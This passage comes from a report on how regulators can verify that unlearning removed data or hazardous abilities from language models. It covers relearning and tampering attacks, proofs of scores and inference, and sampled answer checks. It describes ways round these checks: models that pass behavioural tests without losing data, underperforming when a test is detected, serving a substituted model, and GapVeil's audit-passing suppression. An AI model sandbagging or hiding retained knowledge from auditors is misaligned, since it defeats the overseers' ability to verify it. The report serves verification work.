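The first part is what the removal eliminated, and the second is what remains, which Goel and colleagues call residual knowledge and measure in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question with even odds, so a value near zero means that the classifiers detected almost no shared information.

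They tested five approximate methods on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, using three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The residual knowledge was as follows:

| Method | Llama, 8 billion | Gemma, 9 billion | Qwen, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent: raise the loss on the forget set | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Gradient difference: also train on the retain set | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
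| Negative preference optimisation | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| SimNPO, a variant of the previous method | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| RMU, which scrambles internal signals | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Retraining without the forget set | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The near-zero values for retraining show that the classifiers weren't just detecting differences in subject matter between the forget and retain sets. Even the best approximate method had a value more than 20 times that of retraining.

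The audit also found a difference between two preference methods that a standard score missed. On the Gemma model, both had a "forget quality" of 0.73, which measures how closely a model's behaviour matches that of a retrained one, but one had 0.23 bits of residual knowledge and the other 0.13. Across the three models, residual knowledge also correlated more strongly than a membership score with the success of attacks that undo the unlearning by further training (0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51).

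The audit gives a lower bound on the information left in the model, because it counts only what simple classifiers can read. A score of 0.4 bits shows that removal was incomplete, but a score near zero is weaker evidence of success, since the model may still hold the information in a form the classifiers can't use. RMU's low score needs particular caution because RMU works by disturbing the signals that the audit examines. Like Gulati and Wunder, Goel and colleagues tested only data added in fine-tuning, so this audit is also unproven for pretraining data.

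### Searching for deleted records

A newspaper with a list of its 200 articles knows which records to test. A regulator may have a harder job, such as comparing the old and new models to find out which records a developer removed and check that it removed nothing else. The developer will have kept most of the records searched, so even at a low rate, false alarms can outnumber the records correctly identified as removed.

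Suppose a test flags 80 percent of deleted records and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, and there is one deleted record for every 100 others. Among 1,000 deleted records and 100,000 others, it flags 800 correctly and 5,000 wrongly. Its precision, the share of flagged records that really were deleted, is 800 ÷ 5,800, or about 14 percent. In general,

precision = π × t / (π × t + (1 − π) × f)

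where π is the share of records that were deleted, *t* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. If only 200 of 10 million documents were deleted, the same test would flag 160 of them and about 500,000 others, for a precision of 0.03 percent. At one deleted record per 100 others, reducing false alarms to 0.1 percent would raise precision from 14 to 89 percent.

AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare deletions are. Gulati and Wunder tested ways of identifying the forget set by comparing the fine-tuned model with the reference retrain. The two best methods had AUCs above 0.99, but their projected precision was only 37 to 79 percent at one deletion per 100 other records. A verifier should ask for the detection and false alarm rates at the cutoff it will use.

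### Which tests work at each level of access

One of those two tests measures how much each record's loss changed between the versions. The other also computes a gradient for each record and checks whether it lines up with the change in the weights. They performed about equally well, but the first took 0.067 seconds per record on one graphics processor and the second took 0.108 seconds. The first needs only output probabilities, so a verifier with access to both versions has little reason to ask for the weights for this kind of test.

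| Access | Usable tests | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replies only | Planted markers and watermarks | Marks added before training |
| Output probabilities from the new model | Membership inference | Matched unused records and, to validate the test, a reference retrain |
| Output probabilities from both versions | Change in loss on each record; targeted shift | A reference retrain to set the scale for targeted shift |
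| Internal signals from both versions | Information-decomposition audit | Examples from the forget and retain sets |
| Full weights of both versions | Gradient comparison; reconstruction of training records | Computing power and secure facilities |

A developer could also run the two-version comparison itself and report the result, as *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposes. The verifier would then need proof that the developer had used the right models. Xue and colleagues warn more generally that a dishonest developer can make a model pass behavioural tests without removing the data.

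## Testing whether a dangerous ability is gone

A verifier checking for hazardous knowledge may have no list of records to use in a membership test, so it has to test what the model can do. Researchers usually ask the model exam questions and measure how far its score fell after the removal. Stricter researchers then train the model a little further to see how easily the score recovers.

### The WMDP questions and RMU

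Most of this research uses the same test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a public set of 4,157 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. The version described in *ICCU* (2026) has 3,668 questions, 1,273 of them on biology.

Specialists wrote the questions at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Because publishing real weapons knowledge would be dangerous, the questions cover knowledge that is close to it or leads up to it. To see whether this was a fair substitute, Li and colleagues also tested two models on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. The models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.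 A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge a weapon-maker would need, but a high score is harder to interpret because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

Li and colleagues also introduced RMU, under its original name, CUT. Training minimises

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss measures how far the internal signals on hazardous text are from their target, the retain loss measures how far those on ordinary text have drifted, and α sets the balance. CUT's target lay in the direction of a "novice" on the subject instead of a random one. The scores, in percent, were as follows:

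| Model | Exam | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion weights | WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 |
| | WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 |
| | MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| Yi, 34 billion weights | WMDP biology | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| | WMDP cybersecurity | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| | MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.9 | 69.0 |

The method also removed harmless knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers on the models' internal signals, and the classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. An automated prompt search extracted answers from the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. Li and colleagues concluded that the method did more than hide the information, but they had not tried training the models further.

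Some of the exam's questions can also be answered correctly without knowing the biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent on the biology questions. Three language models all picked the right answer to the same 405 of the 1,273 questions when shown only the options. A verifier should leave those questions out, or hide the options and check which answer the model gives the highest probability.

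Test results can also depend on the question format. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an unlearning method that cut a model's compliance with open-ended hazardous requests by 91 percent, but only lowered the model's score on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions from 49.3 to 48.0 percent. The model had mostly learned to refuse, and a verifier who asked only open-ended questions would have thought the knowledge was gone.

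### What further training brings back

A relearning test trains the unlearned model further and measures how much of its ability returns. Training on the same facts used in the test would teach the model the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by training on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others.

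One dataset for this test contains twentieth-century events and their years. Learning the year of one event does not help predict the year of another. So if training the model on some of the dates restores the rest, the rest must still have been stored in the model.

They used 628 questions for training and 157 for testing, on a model with 8 billion weights and three unlearning methods. They compared the result with the original model after the same training:

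recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after training ÷ accuracy of the original model after training

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. Correct guesses count toward this rate. If the original model scores 70 percent, a model that knows nothing and scores 25 percent by guessing has a recovery rate of 36 percent. With the same original model, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 62 percent, which is far above guessing.

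A control model that had never seen the invented birthdays received the same training, and its accuracy on the test birthdays never exceeded 31.2 percent. Training on some of the birthdays therefore did little to teach the others.

Facts added by fine-tuning were easier to remove, with recovery rates below 35 percent for two of the three methods. Tests on benchmarks such as TOFU, which also use fine-tuned facts, may therefore overstate how durable unlearning would be for hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

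Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on another model with 8 billion weights. They tested each method with five ways of searching for better prompts and six ways of altering the model's weights or internal signals. For four of the methods, the table gives percentage scores on the WMDP biology questions and a separate rating of how well the model converses.

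| Method | Plain questions | Best prompts | Best alteration | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Erasure of Language Memory is the best of the four by the first column, but altering the model restored everything. Tamper Attack Resistance held up best against such changes, but the resulting model often had trouble writing fluently. Che and colleagues found that as few as 16 steps of further training could undo leading methods.

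Results like these depend on how thorough the tester is. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), some well-known unlearning methods slowed relearning only at low learning rates, and none prevented it once the experimenters had tried a wide enough range of rates. A developer's report of a single failed attempt at relearning is therefore weak evidence that the ability is gone.

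Newer defences do better in limited tests. With a common unlearning method, relearning on 60 examples brought a 7-billion-weight model's biology score to 63 percent. With the defence proposed in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), the score reached only 36 percent. However, a determined person could collect many more than 60 examples.

Unlearning can also be reversed without any training. Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits, which can erase the small changes that unlearning made. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when the weights are compressed to four bits each, and warns anyone who relies on unlearning for safety certification. A verifier should test every compressed version that the developer sells or releases.

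A relearning test can show that a model still contains knowledge, but it can't prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that if each fact were hidden separately, training the model on some facts might not reveal the others. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which nobody can divide into independent facts.

### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

Further training can bring back much less knowledge of a subject if the model was never trained on text about it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which could let them back in. Even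 the most thorough use of the classifier increased training computation by less than 1 percent.

The stricter filter lowered the model's score on the 868 biology questions that were hard to guess from 43.0 to 35.4 percent. When the answer options were hidden, the score fell from 36.3 to 24.4 percent, about the level of guessing. The model's general knowledge hardly changed.

The filtered models' main advantage appeared in the relearning tests. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood. Training on Wikipedia articles with no hazardous content quickly weakened those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

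Bogen and colleagues' warning about information in the prompt also applies to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and the filtered models answered well when the summary was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal signals on hazardous subjects, prevented this. But none of the combinations withstood further training together with a prompt that supplied the relevant information. If a product can search the web, a verifier should test it with search switched on.

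Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained a "medium"-sized model from scratch. Filtering lowered its WMDP score from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They call this a 33 percent reduction because the score without filtering was 8.7 points above random guessing, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. They left relearning tests to future work, so the experiment doesn't show how durable the reduction was.

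In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so a history article could lose a sentence about surgery and keep the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

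They also measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on to match a model trained on unfiltered data. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as much text as the one treated with RMU, and the model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as much. Before this training, the RMU model had been by far the worst of the three at predicting medical text. A verifier who ranked the models by that initial performance would have judged the RMU model to have lost the most medical ability, although it was the easiest to restore.

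### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Filtering requires retraining, which developers want to avoid. Lee, Foote and colleagues tried distillation in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs.

Their first experiment undermines a common check for unlearning, which compares a model's outputs with those of a model retrained without the unwanted data. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean text. When they then trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A verifier who relied on comparing outputs would have passed the bilingual model, although it still held most of the Korean it was supposed to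 have lost.

A student that started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the clean model. The method also worked when the teacher was an ordinary unlearned model, as the student picked up the teacher's visible behavior but not its hidden abilities. Such a student is also well suited to a replay check, because its training log should begin with fresh random weights.

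Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here β sets the strength of the noise. When α is 0 the model is undamaged, and when α and β are both 1 the student starts from scratch. More damage made relearning slower but took more computation to repair. At its strongest, the method was as resistant to relearning as retraining on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60 to 80 percent as much computation.

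Those results come from small models and artificial tasks. On Gemma 2, with 2 billion weights, the method slowed relearning of the WMDP subjects, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.9 percent. Some other methods had a similar trade-off between slowing relearning and preserving general knowledge. Lee and colleagues think this happened because they did too little repair, using only 0.015 percent as much data as the original training.

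Another approach is to train the model so that hazardous knowledge collects in parts that the developer can cut out. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does this with selected weights and reports that the method tolerates labelling errors and resists relearning. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses models with many sub-networks, called experts, and moves the knowledge into experts that the developer removes before delivery. On Gemma 4, this method also lowered scores on neighbouring subjects to about 60 percent, much as RMU did. The developer does later training on the complete model before cutting out the experts, so a verifier would need to ask what happened to the complete version.

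Among the experiments here that give a model's size, the largest relearning test used a model with 8 billion weights, the largest filtering experiment one with 6.9 billion and the largest distillation experiment one with 2 billion. RMU was scored on a model with 34 billion weights, but without a relearning test. Frontier models are far larger, and Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less text to recover, relative to the amount used to train them.

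### What a verifier can do without the weights

A verifier with only a chat interface can show that the removal failed by getting a correct and dangerous answer. Not getting one is weaker evidence that the removal worked, because the worst behaviour the verifier finds is only a lower limit on what the model can do. In *REBEL* (2026), several unlearned models scored close to guessing on standard questions, but an automated search that kept refining its prompts recovered some of the missing knowledge. A developer could also train its model to underperform whenever it detects a test.

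The verifier can ask for more by requesting a supervised relearning test, in which the weights stay on the developer's machines or at a neutral facility. Based on the experiments above, it could work like this:

1. The verifier writes a set of independent questions and splits it at random. It hands over one part for training and keeps the other secret.
2. The developer trains the model on the first part, using a range of settings that the verifier chooses.
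3. The verifier puts the secret questions to each resulting model and keeps the highest score.
4. The developer repeats the training on the old model and, if possible, on a clean model that never had the knowledge.

The last step is to compare the new model's score with those of the old model and a clean one. If the old model reaches 70 percent, the clean one 30 and the new one 62, the new model has kept most of the knowledge. The number of questions limits how small a remnant the verifier can detect. With 157 secret questions, a model that only guesses will usually score between 18 and 32 percent, a range wide enough to hide a small remnant. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a ready-made set of such tests, so a regulator wouldn't have to design its own.

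During the test, the developer must switch off any filter that blocks hazardous training data and remove any safeguard that works outside the weights. *K-Bench* (2026) describes unlearning methods that leave the weights unchanged and alter the model's inputs, internal signals or outputs while it runs. If the test covers only the weights, these methods offer no protection.

If the developer says that it filtered its training data, the verifier can ask for a commitment to the filtered corpus. AI companies reveal very little about their filtering, as Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Keeping the documents hidden behind a commitment would also have a safety benefit, since a list of everything the filter removed would be a reading list for someone planning an attack. O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs.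 The commitment would have to cover:

- **The corpus before and after filtering, and the removed documents.** With set hashes, the verifier can check that the kept and removed documents add up to the original corpus. If the developer filters tokens, it should commit to each document before and after editing.
- **The filter.** This includes the word list, the classifier's weights and its cut-off score. When O'Brien and colleagues raised their classifier's cut-off from 0.0105 to 0.5, the share of documents removed from the final stage of training fell from 5.0 to 2.0 percent.
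- **Replacement documents.** Developers often replace what they remove to keep the amount of training the same. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from a larger pool. The replacements have to pass the filter too.
- **Every later stage of training.** A developer could filter the web pages and then fine-tune on unfiltered papers, or on text written by a model that had read them.
- **An estimate of what the filter missed.** The developer can't list the hazardous documents it failed to notice, so this has to come from a sample.

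Published accuracy figures are a poor substitute for that sample. O'Brien and colleagues report that their word list caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents in a test set, but most of these were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them. The ordinary web pages in the set had all been flagged by the word list already, so they couldn't reveal a miss. The 98 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the list catches hazardous web pages written in plain language. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem. When they added the classifier that did best on their artificial test documents to their filter, the model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly.

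Once the developer has committed to the documents that passed the filter, the verifier should instead draw a random sample of them for experts to read. If the experts find no hazardous documents in a sample of 3,000, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.1 percent of the documents that passed are hazardous. A corpus of 10 million could still contain almost 10,000 hazardous documents. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses.

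The verifier would still need a proof of training or a replay check to show that the developer trained on the filtered corpus, and a relearning test to show whether the filtering worked.

### Stating removal as a cost

No test can establish that an ability is gone for good, because anyone with enough data and computing power can teach it to a model again. A developer can more credibly state how much training it would take to restore the ability. For example, it might claim that raising the model's score on secret questions from 27 to 50 percent took at least 300 million tokens of specialist text, whichever of the agreed training methods the testers used. A regulator could check that claim and require a minimum amount of training. Such a standard would also distinguish RMU from filtering, which an ordinary exam score may not do.

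The number is hard to interpret without a comparison. Deeb and Roger object that nobody knows how many training steps distinguish hidden knowledge from removed knowledge, and that some methods are designed only to make training slower. The clean model from the supervised test helps with the first problem. If the clean model needs 320 million tokens and the unlearned one needs 300 million, little of the knowledge can have survived in a form that speeds up training. Making a clean version of a frontier model would require a second full training run, so the verifier would probably have to rely on pairs of smaller models trained in the same way.

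Even the best result so far is a modest barrier. The filtered models withstood further training on 300 million tokens, but that is less than 0.06 percent of the amount used to train them originally, and each relearning run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps of training could almost certainly run thousands more. They think good data would be harder to get, perhaps requiring tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. A cost standard should therefore count data and expertise as well as computing power.

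The strongest objection is that restoring a removed ability gets easier over time. Researchers find training methods that need less data and computation, and other models become able to write specialist text that people once had to collect. *TamperBench* puts the best models with downloadable weights only several months behind closed models. Once a downloadable model has the same dangerous ability, people can use that model instead of restoring the ability in one that lost it.

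A regulator can partly address this by dating the claim, naming the methods tested and requiring a new test when better methods appear. It should also compare how hard it is to restore the ability with how hard it is to get it elsewhere. If a free model already offers the same help, the regulator can't infer much about public safety from how hard the ability is to restore in the developer's model. If the developer has released the weights, it can't recall the copies even if a later test shows that the protection no longer works.

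## Proving test results on secret weights and tying them to the model in service

A regulator that sets a limit on a test score needs to trust the score. If the weights are secret, the developer runs the test itself and could use a different model, mark the answers wrongly or make up the result. A zero-knowledge proof can rule this out for a model the developer has committed to. The regulator still needs separate evidence that the same model answers the public's questions.

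### Committing to the weights before seeing the questions

*zkLLMPoT* sets out a protocol for proving a score, in this order:

1. **Agree on the measure.** The regulator chooses what to measure and which results it will accept. The developer turns the measure and the model's architecture into a circuit.
2. **Commit to the weights.** The developer sends the regulator a commitment to the finished model.
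3. **Reveal the questions.** Only now does the regulator choose the test texts and send them.
4. **Prove the score.** The developer runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights produce the score it reports. The regulator accepts if the proof is valid and the score is in the agreed range.

A developer that saw the questions before committing could train a model to do well on those questions and nothing else.

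The default measure is the loss on a text, calculated from the probability *p* that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 to the three tokens of a short text, the loss is 2.77. The loss would be 0 if the model assigned each token a probability of 1.

The proof works backwards from the score. A language model passes a text through a series of layers, and each layer's output is the next one's input. The developer's claim about the score depends on a claim about the last layer's output. Sumcheck, the method that Kaizen uses for training steps, reduces this to one claim about that layer's input and another about its weights. The proof repeats this step for each earlier layer. The remaining claims are about the text, which the regulator has, and the committed values. The developer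 can prove single facts about those values without revealing the rest.

For operations that don't reduce to sums and products, such as exponentials, the developer shows that each result appears in a public table. The regulator has to compute this table independently, because a developer that controlled its contents could choose the results.

### What the timings cover

For a 512-token text, *zkLLMPoT* reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The regulator can check a proof in under half a second. Committing to the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the developer does this only once per model. At the reported rate, committing to 13 billion weights would take about half an hour.

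The experimenters got these figures by timing the main operations separately on tables of made-up numbers of the right size and adding up the times, not by running a complete model. They estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes. The protocol also allows measures of memorisation, fairness and safety, but the experimenters didn't certify any of these for a real model. All the timings come from a graphics processor that nobody else was using, and the same work was up to 70 times slower when the processor was shared.

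The proof covers a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers. Rounding can undo some kinds of unlearning, so a good score for either version doesn't guarantee the same score for the other. The regulator should ask which version the public will use and have the developer prove the score for that one.

### Why the test data must be new

Luck and colleagues turn the idea of committing first into a general rule that the test data must be independent of both the model and its training data. They report that certificates relying on test data the developer already knew have failed on fresh data.

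Ordinary soundness covers only the questions in the test, so a sound proof doesn't show how the model behaves on other questions. Luck and colleagues therefore define security in terms of the model's behavior across the whole population from which the questions are drawn. They keep the usual requirements of completeness, binding and zero knowledge, and add *relaxed knowledge soundness*, under which a developer almost always fails if its committed model misses the standard by more than a stated margin.

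The margin is necessary because a sample may not match the whole population exactly. The commit-sample-prove template meets the definition with any suitable commitment scheme and proof system. The developer commits to its model, the auditor draws a random sample of *n* questions from the population, and the developer proves the model's result on that sample.

They work out the sample size for a limit on a model's error rate, and the same arithmetic applies to a limit on correct answers to hazardous questions. If the limit is *t*, the auditor accepts any model that scores up to *t* + δ on the sample, and can then conclude that its true score is at most *t* + 2δ. The chance of wrongly failing a good model, or of wrongly passing a bad one, is at most

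2 × e^(−2nδ²)

Suppose the limit is 27 percent, close to guessing on a four-option exam. With 10,000 questions and δ at 2 percentage points, the auditor passes a model that scores up to 29 percent and concludes that its true score is no more than 31 percent. Each kind of mistake has a probability below 0.1 percent. With only 868 questions, the number of biology questions in WMDP that were hard to guess, δ would have to be 6.6 points for the same confidence. A pass would then show only that the true score is below about 40 percent, so the model could still have a good deal of biology knowledge.

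Writing 10,000 new questions would cost roughly half a million dollars at the price of the WMDP questions. The regulator couldn't count on reusing them, because the developer sees them during the test, and Luck and colleagues warn against reusing test data that the developer has largely learned. Computing time is a smaller problem. Even if every question took as long to prove as a 512-token text, one graphics processor could prove the answers of a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights in five to seven days.

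### Applying the proof to a deleted article

The regulator can use these proofs to run a membership test on a deleted document, which needs the model's loss on that document and on similar ones that the developer never used. Proving the losses on the newspaper's 200 articles and 200 unused ones, cut to 512 tokens each, would take four and a half to seven hours for the smaller models and about 15 hours for the one with 13 billion weights. If the developer had also committed to the old model, it could prove how much each loss had changed, which would take about twice as long.

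However, the developer already knows the articles, because the deletion request names them. It could train its model to have an ordinary loss on those 200 articles, then commit to that model and prove the result honestly. The regulator can make this harder by waiting until the developer has committed before writing paraphrases of the articles, or questions about facts that only the articles reported. Luck and colleagues acknowledge that their template is harder to apply to privacy than to accuracy, partly because membership tests can take a lot of computation and depend on assumptions about the training data that the auditor can't easily check.

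*zkLLMPoT* covers only the finished model, so a model retrained without the articles and one altered to hide them can have the same loss and produce equally valid proofs. Similarly, a model treated with RMU could produce a valid proof that it passed a hazard exam, although a relearning test would bring much of the knowledge back.

### Proving which model gave an answer

Once a model has passed its tests, the developer can attach a proof to each answer that the committed model produced it. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes it as technically tractable to prove which version of a model is running. An auditor could then tell whether the public is using the model that outsiders tested or a modified one.

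These proofs have become much faster. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues proposed such proofs to stop companies from quietly substituting smaller models, and their system proves a run of the much smaller GPT-2 in about 22 seconds. Solberg's system in *Sable* (2026) proves a run of a model with 32 billion weights on a 4,096-token text in 92.5 seconds. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which can handle a model with 401 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion.

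| System | Weights in the model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 s for one run | 183 KB | Yes |
| Sable, by Solberg | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MB | No |
| FlashProve, by Anthropic | 401 billion | About 9 s for each 1,024 tokens, in batches | 19 MB | Yes |

Proving every answer would still be expensive. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary service needs to read the same text. The cost per answer is small, though, and Solberg estimates it at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

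The systems also differ in how much of a reply they check. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers one token, the one with the highest probability of coming next under the model. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. Neither setting checks the random selection among likely words that a chatbot uses to write its reply. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including this selection, which is determined by a random seed that the developer can't pick.

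A multiple-choice exam needs only one token per question, because each answer is a single letter. A regulator could combine FlashProve with the commit-sample-prove template to test a far larger model than any in the *zkLLMPoT* benchmarks. At the speed Solberg reports, 10,000 questions would take one graphics processor about 26 hours, even if each filled a 1,024-token window. The proof would give the model's answers but not its probabilities, so it couldn't replace a proof of the model's loss on a deleted article.

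Sable and FlashProve both prove the outputs of a whole-number version of the model. This version's most likely token differs from the original model's at 13.7 percent of positions for Sable and 6.8 to 9.4 percent for FlashProve. A developer that serves the original model will therefore be unable to prove many of its honest answers. To avoid this, it would have to serve the whole-number version to the public, and the regulator would have to test that version.

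### Checking a sample of answers

A regulator can reduce the computation required by asking for proofs of only some answers. The developer would log a hash of every question and answer as it served them, and the regulator would later pick entries at random for the developer to prove. Customers' copies of their conversations would show whether the log matched what the developer had sent.

If 5 percent of answers came from the old model, 59 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. At Sable's speed, proving 59 answers of 4,096 tokens would take about an hour and a half. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. Weekly rounds of 59 checks would take more than six years to reach that number, but a developer might still object to revealing anything.

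Anchuri and colleagues reduce the work further by checking only part of the calculation behind each answer. The company commits to every intermediate value, then reveals the values and weights along a randomly chosen path through the network. For the 7-billion-weight model, committing to these values took 5.8 milliseconds, and the customer could check the result in about 12 milliseconds. But the proof discloses the weights on that path, and a single check could miss a change to a small part of the model.

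Song's system also checks random blocks of the calculation, but it hides the weights and works with the ordinary floating-point model, allowing for small rounding differences in each block. Its main weakness for a removal claim is the default tolerance, which lets a developer skip almost half of the computation or replace almost half of the tokens in every answer. In a 2,000-token answer, nearly 1,000 tokens could come from elsewhere, enough to recite a newspaper article or give a set of dangerous instructions. Song chose this tolerance to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, and those companies usually replace the whole answer. With a tolerance of 10 percent, a proof takes about 6.6 times as much work, and a developer could still replace 200 tokens in an answer of that length.

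If a neutral facility holds a copy of the weights, it can use a simpler method. In *TOPLOC*, by Ong et al., the service stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. The facility runs the same text through its own copy and compares the fingerprints. In the paper's experiments, this detected every altered model or prompt with no false alarms, but a regulator without access to the weights can't use this method.

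### Identifying a model from its answers

A regulator with only a chat interface can try a black-box identity test. The regulator records the certified model's answers during the audit, later asks the public service the same questions, and checks whether the two sets of answers follow the same pattern.

This works well if the developer has replaced the model entirely. Suppose the certified model answers "yes" to a certain question 30 percent of the time and the old model 70 percent of the time. The regulator can ask the question 15 times and conclude that something is wrong if it gets at least eight yeses. It then has about a 5 percent chance of accusing an honest developer and the same chance of missing a dishonest one that always serves the old model.

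If the service uses the old model for a random one in twenty queries, the share of yeses rises only from 30 to 32 percent, and the regulator would need about 5,800 queries to detect this with the same error rates. With proofs, 59 random checks would probably include an answer that the developer couldn't prove. Song also says that a customer can't detect occasional substitutions from the text alone, and Anthropic calls judging a model by its output unreliable.

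The developer might also recognise the regulator's questions and send only those to the certified model. To reduce this risk, the regulator could have ordinary customers ask the questions from their own accounts. That wouldn't help against a system designed to make the old model's answers look like an unlearned model's.

### A system that passes the audit and keeps the original model

Tiwary and colleagues describe such a system. They want developers to be able to show that a deletion had an effect, without letting outsiders detect from the chatbot's answers which data somebody asked to delete. Their method keeps two models, the original and an unlearned version, and scores each text by how much less likely it has become:

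gap = average log-probability per token in the original model − average log-probability per token in the unlearned one

If the original model gives a deleted text an average of −0.5 and the unlearned model gives it −7, the gap is 6.5. The audit score is the AUC when this gap is used to tell the forget set from the retain set.

Some unlearning methods score poorly on this audit, so Tiwary and colleagues add a stage called GapWiden. It trains the unlearned model until the gap on the forget set reaches a target, 6 in their experiments, while keeping the gap on the retain set near zero. Because this stage optimizes the same quantity that the audit measures, a high score shows that the training reached its target but is weak evidence that the model has lost the information.

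The second stage, GapVeil, produces the answers that the public sees:

1. The original model drafts an answer.
2. The system calculates the gap for the draft.
3. If the gap is small, the user gets the draft.
4. If it is large, the system rejects the draft and the original model writes another, with the main words of the rejected draft forbidden unless they were in the user's question.

The unlearned model serves only as a detector. The weights that learned from the deleted records still produce every answer, so the result is suppression in the sense used above.

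Tiwary and colleagues applied GapVeil to eleven unlearning methods on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. With an 8-billion-weight model and the largest forget set, the average audit score rose from 0.944 to 0.997. The score for knowledge the system was supposed to keep rose from 0.631 to 0.955, which is unsurprising because the original model writes the answers. They also tested how well an outsider could tell answers about deleted data from other answers, measured by how far the outsider's AUC was from 0.5. With a 3-billion-weight model, this distance ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 without GapVeil and from 0.11 to 0.15 with it.

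The method did less well on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books. On the news articles, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380. Tiwary and colleagues think this happened because the forget and retain sets had so much in common that the filter rejected legitimate answers.

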